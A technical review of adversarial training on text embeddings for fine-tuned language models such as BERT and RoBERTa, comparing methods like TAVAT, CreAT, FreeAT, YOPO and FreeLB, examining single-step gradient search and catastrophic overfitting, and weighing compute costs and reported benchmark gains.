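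Barham and Feizi measured perplexity to test how natural the perturbed texts were. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Their perturbations raised it by 1.09 from an original value of 117.93, while unrestricted perturbations raised it by 4.60 and those of Sato and colleagues raised it by 5.93. Barham and Feizi conclude that more realistic examples regularise better, but their results don't support this, since the most and least realistic methods differ in accuracy by only 0.04 points.

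The paper's pseudocode also departs from its explanation. The method is meant to keep the perturbations of the words that matter most to the answer, but the pseudocode gives every word's perturbation the same length and then ranks the perturbations by length, so the ranking can't identify those words. Using one norm for the whole text, as in the paper's formula for the unrestricted method, would preserve the differences in length that the ranking needs.

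With the best settings for each of the three methods, the perturbed vectors mostly stayed closer to the embedding of their original word than to that of any other word, so the perturbations usually did not amount to replacing a word.

### Sharing perturbations between texts

The same word occurs in many texts, and a direction that raises the loss in one may raise it in another. A method that starts each search from random noise does not reuse directions found in other texts. The formula in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm gives the random starting point a length of about 0.58 times the radius ε. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, they used a radius of 0.4 and three steps of 0.04, so the starting noise was about 0.23 long and the three steps together could add at most 0.12.

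Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, replace the noise with a stored perturbation for each token in the vocabulary. Whenever a token appears, the search starts from its stored perturbation, and the result overwrites it. The method uses labels, and they call it "virtual" adversarial training only because the perturbed embeddings aren't real text.

They also change the limit on size. Each token takes a step of length α along its own gradient, and the result is then multiplied by

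nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ ‖ηⱼ‖

where ηᵢ is the token's perturbation so far. The token with the longest perturbation keeps its full length, and the others shrink. A final projection still holds the whole text within a ball of radius ε, so these aren't independent token balls.

Li and Qiu made the change because some tokens matter more than others, so tokens with larger gradients should be free to move farther. But a single norm for the whole text already allows this, as in the worked example, where one token got 0.3 and the other 0.4. Dividing each gradient by its own length removes the difference in size between them. The factor nᵢ favours tokens whose perturbations have built up over earlier steps and earlier texts, which is not quite the same as favouring tokens with larger gradients.

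The gains were clear on small development sets. On RTE, where the model decides whether one passage implies another, BERT scored 70.0 with neither change, 72.5 with stored starting points, 73.0 with the new limit and 74.0 with both. The RTE development set has only 277 examples, so the 4-point gain amounts to about 11 more correct answers. On the test set, Li and Qiu's method scored 71.0 and Zhu and colleagues' scored 70.1. Li and Qiu report an overall advantage of 0.4 points.

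Li and Qiu also added the stored vectors permanently to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned the model without adversarial training. The RTE score rose from 63.5 to 72.0. Even vectors from training on CoLA, a different task, raised it to 70.0. Much of the method's benefit on RTE may therefore come from better starting embeddings rather than from training the model to resist perturbations.

Pan and colleagues take the sharing of perturbations further by perturbing the embedding matrix itself, so all occurrences of a token in the batch move together. The gradient for a token's row in the matrix is the sum of its gradients at every place the token occurs in the batch. They take one step under the L∞ norm, which shifts each coordinate of the row by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Rows for tokens that don't occur in the batch have a gradient of zero and don't change.

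At the same radius, perturbing the embedding matrix is a more limited attack than perturbing each occurrence of a word separately. If "good" must move one way to raise the loss in one review and the opposite way in another, a single shift can't do both. Perturbing the matrix still gave slightly better average scores over seven GLUE tasks: 85.2 versus 84.6 for BERT-large, and 89.4 versus 89.0 for RoBERTa-large, a version of BERT with improved pre-training. Both methods also included a contrastive loss, which draws the model's representations of the original and perturbed text together and pushes those of different texts apart.

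The radii that Pan and colleagues tried, from 0.0001 to 0.02, are much smaller than those of Zhu and colleagues, largely because they are measured in a different norm. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers per embedding, so for a text of 30 tokens, a shift of 0.001 in every coordinate has an L2 length of 0.001 × √(30 × 1,024), or about 0.18.

### Perturbing what the encoder produces

A fine-tuned language model usually consists of a large pre-trained encoder and a small classifier on top. The encoder turns each token's embedding into a contextual representation, a vector that also reflects the rest of the text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* that ordinary perturbations often make the classifier err while hardly changing the encoder's representations, so that training improves only the classifier.

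One experiment compared the encoder's output before and after perturbation on four tasks. On sentiment analysis and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the output changed considerably, and adversarial training raised accuracy by about one point. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the perturbations changed the output no more than random noise did, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

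Their method, CreAT, still perturbs the input embeddings but searches for the δ that maximises

D − τS

Here D measures the distance between the model's answer and the right one, and S is the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs with and without the perturbation. A larger τ puts more weight on disturbing the encoder, and τ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. Like the KL divergence in virtual adversarial training, S has zero gradient at δ = 0, because the similarity is at its maximum of 1 there. The new term therefore affects the search only once δ has moved away from zero.

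With one or two steps and a radius of 0.1, CreAT raised BERT's average score on five of the harder tasks from 56.3 to 58.3, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 55.5. The largest difference was in reading comprehension, where BERT scored 65.3 without adversarial training, 63.0 with the ordinary kind and 68.0 with CreAT. On two simpler sentence-classification tasks, CreAT did about as well as the existing methods.

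These results fit Wu and colleagues' explanation, but four tasks are limited evidence that adversarial training works by disturbing the encoder. The comparison also depends on the step size. On HellaSwag, Zhu and colleagues' method scored 36.6 with a step size of 0.1 and 39.8 with 0.001. Two steps of 0.001 cover only 2% of the radius, so the method did best on this task when the gradient hardly moved the perturbation.

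## What a single gradient step finds

A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation in the norm ball if the loss rises in the same direction everywhere in the ball. Otherwise it can miss, by an amount that depends on how much the loss surface curves within the ball.

### The best perturbation on a straight slope

The one-step formulas treat the loss as linear near the original embeddings X:

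L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + g · δ

Under the L2 norm, g · δ equals ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and δ. The best perturbation therefore has the full length ε and points along the gradient g, and the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₂.

Coordinate i contributes gᵢδᵢ to the predicted rise, and the L∞ constraint limits this contribution to at most ε|gᵢ|. The fast gradient sign method reaches this limit in every coordinate, so its predicted rise is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates. For g = (3, 4) and ε = 1, the L2 solution is (0.6, 0.8) with a predicted rise of 5, and the L∞ solution is (1, 1) with a predicted rise of 7.

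Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why tiny changes can raise the loss so much. If n coordinates have gradients of average size m, the predicted rise under the L∞ norm is εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. A network they trained on digits with each pixel randomly shifted by ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples, almost as many as after ordinary training.

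### Training with one step as a penalty on the gradient

Putting the one-step solution back into the approximation gives the loss that training lowers:

L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + ε‖g‖

The norm of g is L2 for an L2 ball and L1 for an L∞ ball. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, derive the L∞ version for images. To first order, one-step adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient's size. It favours models whose loss is low and flat around each training text. Miyato and colleagues minimise the sum of the ordinary and perturbed losses, about 2L(X) + ε‖g‖, so their penalty has half as much weight relative to the loss as it would if they minimised the perturbed loss alone.

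This reading also justifies treating δ as a constant during the weight update. With δ fixed along g, a small change in the weights changes g · δ by ε times the component of the change in g that lies along g. To first order, that component equals the change in the length of g, so the update follows the slope of the penalty.

Adding ε‖g‖ to the loss directly would require differentiating the gradient itself, which takes more computation. The perturbation gives nearly the same effect with two ordinary backward passes.

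### A case where one step is exact

Logistic regression computes a score w · x + b and uses its sign to choose between two answers. Let the margin m be the score when the right answer is the positive one, and minus the score otherwise. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Since the score is linear in x, the perturbation of length ε that raises the loss most is parallel to w, in the direction that lowers the margin. It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖.

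If ‖w‖ = 5, ε = 0.1 and the margin starts at 1, the margin falls to 0.5, the model's probability for the right answer falls from 73% to 62%, and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.474. The gradient's length is ‖w‖ times the probability of the wrong answer, or 5 × 0.269 = 1.34, so the linear estimate of the new loss is slightly lower, at 0.313 + 0.1 × 1.34 = 0.448.

The estimate is too low because the loss is curved, with a gradient that grows as the margin shrinks. But the gradient's direction stays the same, so no other perturbation in the ball increases the loss more than the one-step perturbation, and further steps would end at the same point after projection.

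Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One gradient step finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this model too, and it raised the error from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A text classifier that averages the word embeddings and applies logistic regression to the average would behave the same way. BERT, with its many layers, doesn't have a linear score.

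The logistic case also shows how the gradient penalty differs from weight decay. Weight decay adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, while adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖ from the margin, inside the loss. Once the model is confident about an example, the subtraction has little effect, but weight decay continues at full strength. In classifying the ten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. A weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too large and left the training error above 5%.

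### A case where one step falls short

Suppose a perturbation with coordinates r₁ and r₂ raises the loss by

r₁ + (h/2) r₂²

The surface has a slope of 1 along r₁ and curves upward along r₂, with curvature h. The gradient is (1, hr₂), which is (1, 0) at zero. One step therefore goes to (ε, 0) and raises the loss by ε.

The true maximum lies on the edge of the ball, where r₁ = ε cos φ and r₂ = ε sin φ. As φ increases from zero, the loss changes at the rate

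ε sin φ · (hε cos φ − 1)

When hε ≤ 1, the bracket is never positive, so turning away from the gradient only lowers the loss and one step is optimal. When hε is greater than 1, turning raises the loss until cos φ = 1/(hε), where the total rise is hε²/2 + 1/(2h).

With h = 4, one step is optimal up to a radius of ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.5, it raises the loss by 0.5, while the largest possible increase is 0.625. At ε = 1, it raises the loss by 1, less than half the largest possible increase of 2.125, which occurs at about (0.25, 0.97).

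Extra steps don't help if the search starts at zero. Everywhere on the r₁ axis the gradient is (1, 0), so the search never leaves the axis. A start slightly to one side is enough to get it moving, as in this example with h = 4, ε = 1 and steps of length 1:

| Starting point | Rise after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.30 | 1.68 | 1.95 |

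If the slope along r₁ were s instead of 1, one step would be optimal as long as hε ≤ s. In the extreme case of virtual adversarial training, the slope at X is zero in every direction, so the search has to start from a random point.

One step therefore works better when the radius is small and the loss has low curvature. Mądry and colleagues likewise observed that one-step examples were reasonable to train on at small radii. The example above doesn't show how curved a language model's loss is within the radii researchers use, so they have to measure it.

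### One step and several steps on film reviews

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) perturbed BERT's embeddings of 1,000 random IMDB film reviews from the test set, once with a single gradient step and once with several (they don't state how many). The two perturbations of each review had the same sign in over 90% of their coordinates. This held for a model with ordinary fine-tuning, and even more clearly for one trained on multi-step perturbations. They concluded that the extra steps are redundant in adversarial training for language models.

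Agreement in 90% of signs is well above the roughly 50% expected from two unrelated directions, but it doesn't account for the sizes of the coordinates. If all coordinates had the same size, 90% agreement would mean a cosine of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees. If instead the 10% that disagree in sign were ten times as large as the others, the two perturbations would be almost 150 degrees apart. This example is artificial, but gradients in text can be uneven because the answer often depends on a few words. In a review of average length, 10% of the coordinates equals the number in 27 whole words.

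Comparing signs also doesn't measure the loss. In the curved example with h = 4 and ε = 0.5, the one-step perturbation is 60 degrees away from the best one but still achieves 80% of the possible rise in loss. Low sign agreement could therefore be harmless, and there could be a real difference in loss even when agreement is high. The ratio of the losses the two searches reach would be a more direct measurement.

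Film reviews may also be an easy case because they have only two classes. With more classes, a search can start toward one wrong answer before another becomes easier to reach, which changes the direction of the gradient. The comparison is also with another gradient search, not the true maximum.

The remaining difference seems to affect training. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025), multi-step training did slightly better against a word-substitution attack than one-step training from a random start when both ran for 30 passes over the data, but it took three times as long.

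### Catastrophic overfitting in image models

A search that works well at the start of training can stop working later, because training changes the loss surface. In image models this can happen suddenly, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They trained a CIFAR-10 network using single steps that started from zero perturbation and were as long as the allowed radius, 8/255. The network classified 85.18% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under an attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

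In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a one-step adversarial training run as it failed. For over 20 epochs (passes over the training data), the average loss under PGD, a many-step attack, was never more than 1.05 times the loss under the one-step attack, so one step was almost as good as many. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

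They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss surface had changed from nearly linear to so curved that the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the rest of the ball.

One-step training allows this failure because it lowers the loss at only one perturbed point per image. The network can do that by becoming robust throughout the ball, or by curving the loss surface so that the step lands where the loss is low. In the second case, the gradient-penalty interpretation no longer holds, because a small gradient at the image doesn't imply a low loss nearby. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training*, similarly link the failure to training only on perturbations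 of the maximum size, without the smaller ones in between.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero brought gradient alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the failure.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their current values. Along such lines after the collapse, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Gradient descent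 on that loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

Even an attack with several steps can fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the model.

The cause of catastrophic overfitting is still in dispute. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* describes it as poorly understood and attributes it to rapid growth in the mixed Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The data also matter. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) induced it by modifying natural image datasets.

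One-step training tends to work at small radii and fail at larger ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step and multi-step methods performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 6/255, and on ImageNet plain one-step training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. Two-step training also failed on CIFAR-10, but only at larger radii than one-step training.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that larger steps make the collapse more likely, and that images with large gradients are the first to cause it. In a real network, slope and curvature may well increase together, which could explain the finding about gradients even though a steeper slope makes one step more reliable in the worked example.

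### Noise, linearisation and other remedies

Wong and colleagues addressed this by starting the single step from a random point in the ball. Accuracy under the 50-step attack rose from 0.00% to 44.01%, and to 46.06% with a slightly longer step. With a step of twice the radius, it fell back to 0.00%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because clipping, which cuts each coordinate back to the ball, leaves a shorter perturbation on average, and the linear approximation works better for shorter perturbations. They don't credit the randomness itself. In their test, a step of 7/255 from zero gave 45.35% robust accuracy and the random start gave 45.60%, while the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35% even when they stopped training before the collapse. The random start stopped working at a radius of 10/255.

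de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got further by using more noise and no clipping. Their method shifts each pixel by a random amount of up to twice the radius and then takes a full gradient step from there. Clipping would cut away part of that step and leave a perturbation closer to pure noise. These perturbations are *longer* on average than those from Wong and colleagues' random start, so shortness can't be the whole explanation. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface. Their method matched or exceeded the best earlier one-step results at a third of the cost, though *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that it still collapses at larger radii.

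Another approach is to make the linear approximation more accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)), which grows as the gradients at the image x and at a random nearby point x + η diverge in direction. It prevented collapse at radii of up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but it has to differentiate gradients, which made training about three times slower than plain one-step training.

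Li and Yu instead penalise the error of the linear approximation itself:

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ|

In the worked example with h = 4, this error is zero at the end of a step from zero, even though the surface curves steeply to the side. Li and Yu's random starting point is therefore important. Their method takes 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 13.2 for TRADES, a ten-step method. Under a 50-step attack, Li and Yu's method reached 49.6% accuracy and TRADES reached 49.0%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, it reached 44.3% and TRADES reached 46.4%.

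Pan lets the collapse happen and then reverses it. Whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops sharply, the method resets the weights to their running average, which lags behind the recent change. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The reset works only if the running average stays robust, which it doesn't under plain one-step training, so Pan also adds two penalties. Despite these remedies, *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle for fast adversarial training.

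### Does it happen with text embeddings?

No published study appears to have reported or looked for catastrophic overfitting with perturbed text embeddings. The research above is all on images, mostly with L∞-bounded perturbations.

The closest evidence from text shows no collapse, but it comes from other kinds of tests. Yang and colleagues trained BERT with one step for up to 40 epochs and measured its accuracy under a word-substitution attack. On film reviews, accuracy fell slightly after 30 epochs, which they attribute to perturbations becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. Miyato and colleagues found that their model eventually got worse at resisting one-step perturbations of test reviews, whereas in catastrophic overfitting this resistance improves. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that one-step training protected the chat model Gemma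 about as well as ten-step training, but tested the one-step version against only one attack, which changes real tokens.

None of these experiments tested a model trained on one-step perturbations against a long search inside the training ball. The sign comparison on film reviews did not either, because neither of its two models was trained that way.

Single-step training may be less prone to collapse with text, partly because fine-tuning is short. Three passes over 8,500 examples in batches of 32 take about 800 updates, while the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded came after roughly 9,000. The perturbations are also often small compared with the distances between words.

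Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the early success of one-step training to the random weights that image networks start from, which give well-aligned gradients. This explanation doesn't apply to fine-tuning a language model, which starts from pre-trained weights.

A collapse could also go unnoticed. Most researchers who perturb embeddings want better accuracy on ordinary text, and in image models, accuracy on ordinary images rises during the collapse. The perturbations could therefore stop acting as a regulariser without any visible sign. Researchers could check for this with little compute by running 20 or more steps from random starts on a few hundred texts after each epoch, and comparing the resulting loss with the loss after one step.

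## What extra steps cost and how their gradients are reused

Each extra step in the search needs a gradient at a new point, which takes another forward and backward pass through the whole network. Several methods reduce this computation by getting more use out of each gradient.

### Counting passes

Ordinary training takes one pass per batch, running the network forward to compute the loss and then backward to compute the gradients. PGD with K steps takes one pass per step and another to update the weights, or K + 1 passes per batch.

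With a fixed compute budget, a researcher can use fewer steps and train for more epochs. Ten epochs with five steps take 10 × (5 + 1) = 60 passes per example, and thirty epochs with one step take 30 × (1 + 1) = 60. Yang and colleagues therefore compared 30 epochs of their one-step method with 10 epochs of five-step PGD. The one-step run makes three times as many weight updates, each based on a less thorough search.

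The exchange is only roughly equal because a search step needs only the input gradient and can skip computing the weight gradients. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts a forward pass plus a backward pass for the input gradient at about 4ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Computing the weight gradients as well brings the total to about 6ND. An update with K search steps then takes about (4K + 6)ND operations, so thirty one-step epochs take about 15% more computation than ten five-step epochs.

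In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and training with seven-step PGD took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. That ratio falls between the factor of 8 expected from counting passes and the 5.7 expected from counting operations.

### Why this weighed on pre-trained models

Extra steps multiply the computation by the same factor for small and large networks, but each pass takes more computation in a large network. More processors can speed up training by splitting each batch, but they can't run the steps in parallel because each step starts where the previous one ended.

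Researchers also rarely fine-tune a model just once. Adversarial training adds three settings to choose (the radius, the step size and the number of steps), and small tasks need several runs with different random seeds because the scores vary so much. The extra passes multiply the computation in every run. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) call these passes potentially "prohibitively expensive" for large pre-trained models and use random noise instead of searching for adversarial perturbations.

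Compute still influences the choice of method. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), FreeLB scored exactly the same on a base-sized model as a consistency penalty that needed less compute. The team kept the penalty when it moved to a larger model.

### FreeAT: a weight update at every step

A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the input. PGD uses only the input gradient while searching for a perturbation. A method from Shafahi and colleagues, often called FreeAT, uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation after every pass. It trains on the same batch m times in a row to give each image several steps, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

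With m = 8, CIFAR-10 training took 785 minutes. The resulting network correctly classified 46.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack and 86.0% of clean images, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the network trained with seven-step PGD.

The method is "free" only compared with a long ordinary training run. Wong and colleagues point out that it still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes. Fine-tuning has few epochs to divide by m. With three planned epochs and m = 3, the model would go through the data only once.

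FreeAT also carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next. This makes some sense for images, where a given coordinate is always the same pixel. In text, the fifth token is a different word each time, so a direction that raised the loss in one text is less likely to raise it in another.

Zhu and colleagues raise a different objection, the stale-gradient problem. FreeAT updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time, so each update uses a gradient computed before the other changed. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is w(x + δ), with w = 0.1. Lowering δ raises the loss, so the perturbation moves down. If the same update changes w to −0.05, the lower δ reduces the loss instead.

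This may matter less in fine-tuning than the example suggests. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 on the paraphrase task MRPC, so the weights changed very little between steps.

### YOPO: extra moves through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, start from the fact that a perturbation of the input acts directly on the first layer only. Everything later in the network depends on it through that layer's output. By the chain rule,

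∇L = p · J

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, p is its gradient with respect to the first layer's output, and J is the derivative of that output with respect to the perturbation. Computing p takes a full pass, but J needs only the first layer.

YOPO uses one full forward and backward pass to compute p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. It then holds p fixed and updates the perturbation n times, recomputing only J, the first layer's Jacobian. It repeats this process m times, sums the weight gradients from the full passes, and updates the weights once. With m = 5 and n = 3, YOPO updates the perturbation 15 times using five full passes and some extra computation in the first layer.

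Training a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 476 minutes with this version, compared with 2,713 for ten-step PGD, 667 for FreeAT and 233 for ordinary training. All three adversarial methods reached between 47.0% and 48.0% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

The moves that reuse p may do less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues note that the first layer in the original implementation is linear, so J is constant. Three moves with the same p and J amount to one move three times as long. The saving over PGD would then come from the longer moves and from using the weight gradients of every pass.

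### The FreeLB algorithm

FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps YOPO's single weight update and drops the cheap moves. For a batch with embeddings X, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ₀. Each coordinate is a random number between −ε and ε, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. Set a running total G to zero.
2. Run the model on X plus the current perturbation and compute the loss.
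3. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the perturbation.
4. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to G.
5. Move the perturbation a distance α along its own gradient, and project it back if it has left the ball.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have run K times.
7. Update the weights once, by moving them against G.

The weights stay fixed until the last line, so no gradient is stale. The algorithm approximately minimises

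E [ (1/K) Σ max L(f(X + δₜ), y) ]

The sum runs from t = 0 to K − 1. Each maximum covers the points within αt of the random start and within ε of X. PGD trains on one perturbed version of each text, while FreeLB trains on the average over K versions, as if the batch were K times larger.

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect better accuracy from training on all K perturbed versions of an input. A learning method that is invariant to T transformations of its input can have an error on new data up to √T times smaller than a method that is not. The argument is suggestive at best here, because the K versions are neighbouring points on one short path.

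The algorithm never trains on the perturbation produced by its last step. With K = 2, it averages the loss at a random point and the loss one step away from that point. This is close to Miyato and colleagues' one-step update, which adds the loss at the original text to the loss one step away. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on the four largest of eight GLUE tasks and K = 3 on the four smallest, so the perturbations they trained on were at most one or two steps from their random starting points.

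The steps were also short, and the random start, about 0.58 times the radius ε, is almost at right angles to the gradient. With the published settings, the longest perturbation used in training is therefore typically 60% to 88% of the radius, depending on the task. The projection would hardly ever change the perturbation, and the radius would matter mainly because it sets the size of the initial noise.

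### What FreeLB saves

| Method | Full passes per example over E epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | E |
| PGD with one step | 2E |
| PGD with K steps | (K + 1)E |
| FreeAT | E |
| YOPO | mE, plus mnE through the first layer only |
| FreeLB | KE |

FreeLB takes one fewer pass per update than PGD, but with K = 3 it still takes three times as many as ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that adversarial training "still takes significant overhead".

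FreeLB may not even save computation over PGD. Zhu and colleagues write that computing the weight gradients adds almost nothing to the backward pass. But if it takes 2ND operations, K-step FreeLB needs 6K·ND and K-step PGD needs (4K + 6)ND. The two are equal at K = 3, and FreeLB needs more when K is larger. This assumes that the PGD code skips the weight gradients during the search, which not all code does.

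Later papers by Aghajanyan and colleagues and by Zuo, Liang and colleagues (*ARCH*, 2021) list 1 + S passes for S steps of FreeLB, but the published algorithm needs only K passes for K steps. The two counts agree if S leaves out the final update to the perturbation, which the algorithm never uses.

### One dropout mask for all steps

Zhu and colleagues use the same dropout mask, which determines which numbers are set to zero, for all K steps of an update. If the mask changed at each step, each step would follow the gradient of a different thinned-out network, and the resulting perturbation might not be especially damaging to any of them.

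Keeping the same mask across the gradient steps of an update is still consistent with the purpose of dropout, which is to lower the average loss over many masks. Each update estimates that average from a single mask, and later updates use different ones.

### Accuracy in the FreeLB experiments

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. The score on the implication task RTE rose from 66.4 to 70.1, but accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8 to 83.5. For RoBERTa-large, the overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with an ensemble of seven FreeLB models for each task.

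The development sets allow a closer comparison. For RoBERTa-large on three small tasks, the median scores over five random seeds were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Training method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 85.6 (1.7) | 67.6 (1.3) | 90.7 (0.5) |
| PGD | 87.4 (0.9) | 69.7 (1.2) | 90.9 (0.2) |
| FreeAT | 86.7 (15) | 68.8 (1.3) | 90.7 (0.4) |
| YOPO, n = 2 | 87.1 (1.4) | 70.4 (0.9) | 90.4 (0.6) |
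| YOPO, n = 3 | 87.1 (0.2) | 69.9 (1.2) | 90.7 (0.4) |
| FreeLB, new mask at each step | 87.1 (1.3) | 69.3 (1.2) | 90.9 (0.7) |
| FreeLB, one mask | 88.1 (1.2) | 71.1 (0.9) | 91.4 (0.7) |

The spread of 15 for FreeAT on RTE comes from one of five runs, which failed to converge. One PGD run also failed to converge on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity.

FreeLB with one mask had the highest median on all eight tasks that Zhu and colleagues compared, so its lead is probably not just luck, but it is small. On RTE, the 0.7-point lead over PGD amounts to two of the 277 examples, and on the five tasks not shown here the lead was between 0.08 and 0.35 points. The gain over training without perturbations is larger, about seven examples on RTE. It would be smaller if measured against the 86.6 that RoBERTa's developers reported, which is a point above Zhu and colleagues' own rerun.

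The shared mask seems to matter as much as the accumulated gradients. Without it, FreeLB did no better than PGD on any of the three tasks. Zhu and colleagues say they reused masks in all their RoBERTa experiments, presumably including the PGD runs. They also gave PGD, FreeAT and FreeLB the same step size and number of steps. If they chose these settings for FreeLB, the other two methods were at a disadvantage.

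In the YOPO runs in the table, Zhu and colleagues divided the step size by n, so the perturbation moved the same total distance in smaller steps. They used the whole first transformer block as the "first layer", which avoids the problem with a linear layer. The smaller steps did not raise accuracy. On five other tasks they left the step size undivided, and YOPO's scores came closer to FreeLB's but never exceeded them. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, FreeLB scored 90.61 and YOPO with n = 2 scored 90.59.

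On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, FreeLB also raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easy part and from 64.4% to 65.4% on the hard part. On CommonsenseQA, development accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.8%, but test accuracy was only 0.1 points above the figure already reported for RoBERTa. With FreeLB, ALBERT, a stronger variant of BERT, gained 1.7 points on CoLA and 0.1 on MNLI.

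### How far the loss rises near each example

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a long search finds the true maximum loss in embedding space. They set the radius to 1% of the length of the text's embeddings and ran PGD from 100 random starting points, with steps of 0.005. The searches converged to almost the same loss, whether or not the RoBERTa models had been trained with FreeLB. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same on images. These results are good evidence that a long search is reliable at that radius, but they don't show how close a single step comes to the maximum.

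Having established this, they used 2,000 steps of PGD to measure the largest rise in loss around development examples that all the models classified correctly. They chose a separate radius for each example, such that a reference model still got everything in the ball right. With the FreeLB model as the reference, the median rises were:

| Training method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.00051 | 0.00061 | 0.0102 |
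| PGD | 0.00047 | 0.01282 | 0.0057 |
| FreeLB | 0.00030 | 0.00014 | 0.0036 |

FreeLB has the smallest median on every task, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it makes models more robust in embedding space. The figure for PGD on CoLA is high partly because the PGD-trained model is less confident. That model's loss on the unaltered sentences was already more than 80 times that of the model trained without perturbations.

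The medians are so close to zero that they give little information about the vulnerable examples. On RTE, the standard deviation for the model trained without perturbations was 1.5, about 3,000 times its median, so a few examples must account for most of the rise. Which method looks better on those examples depends on the reference model. The standard deviation on RTE was 0.16 for FreeLB and 1.01 for PGD when the radii were based on the FreeLB model, but 1.11 and 0.18 when they were based on the PGD model. The same reversal occurs on MRPC.

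A smaller rise did not always go with higher accuracy either. Of the three models in this test, the one trained without perturbations had both the largest median rise on MRPC and the best score, at 91.7. The other two each scored 91.2.

### Keeping perturbations for several epochs

Storing a text's perturbation and reusing it in later epochs also saves passes. Yang and colleagues found that one-step perturbations of the same film review had the same sign in 77% to 97% of coordinates from one epoch to the next. A variant of their method computes new perturbations only every second epoch, which takes three quarters as many backward passes as computing them every epoch.

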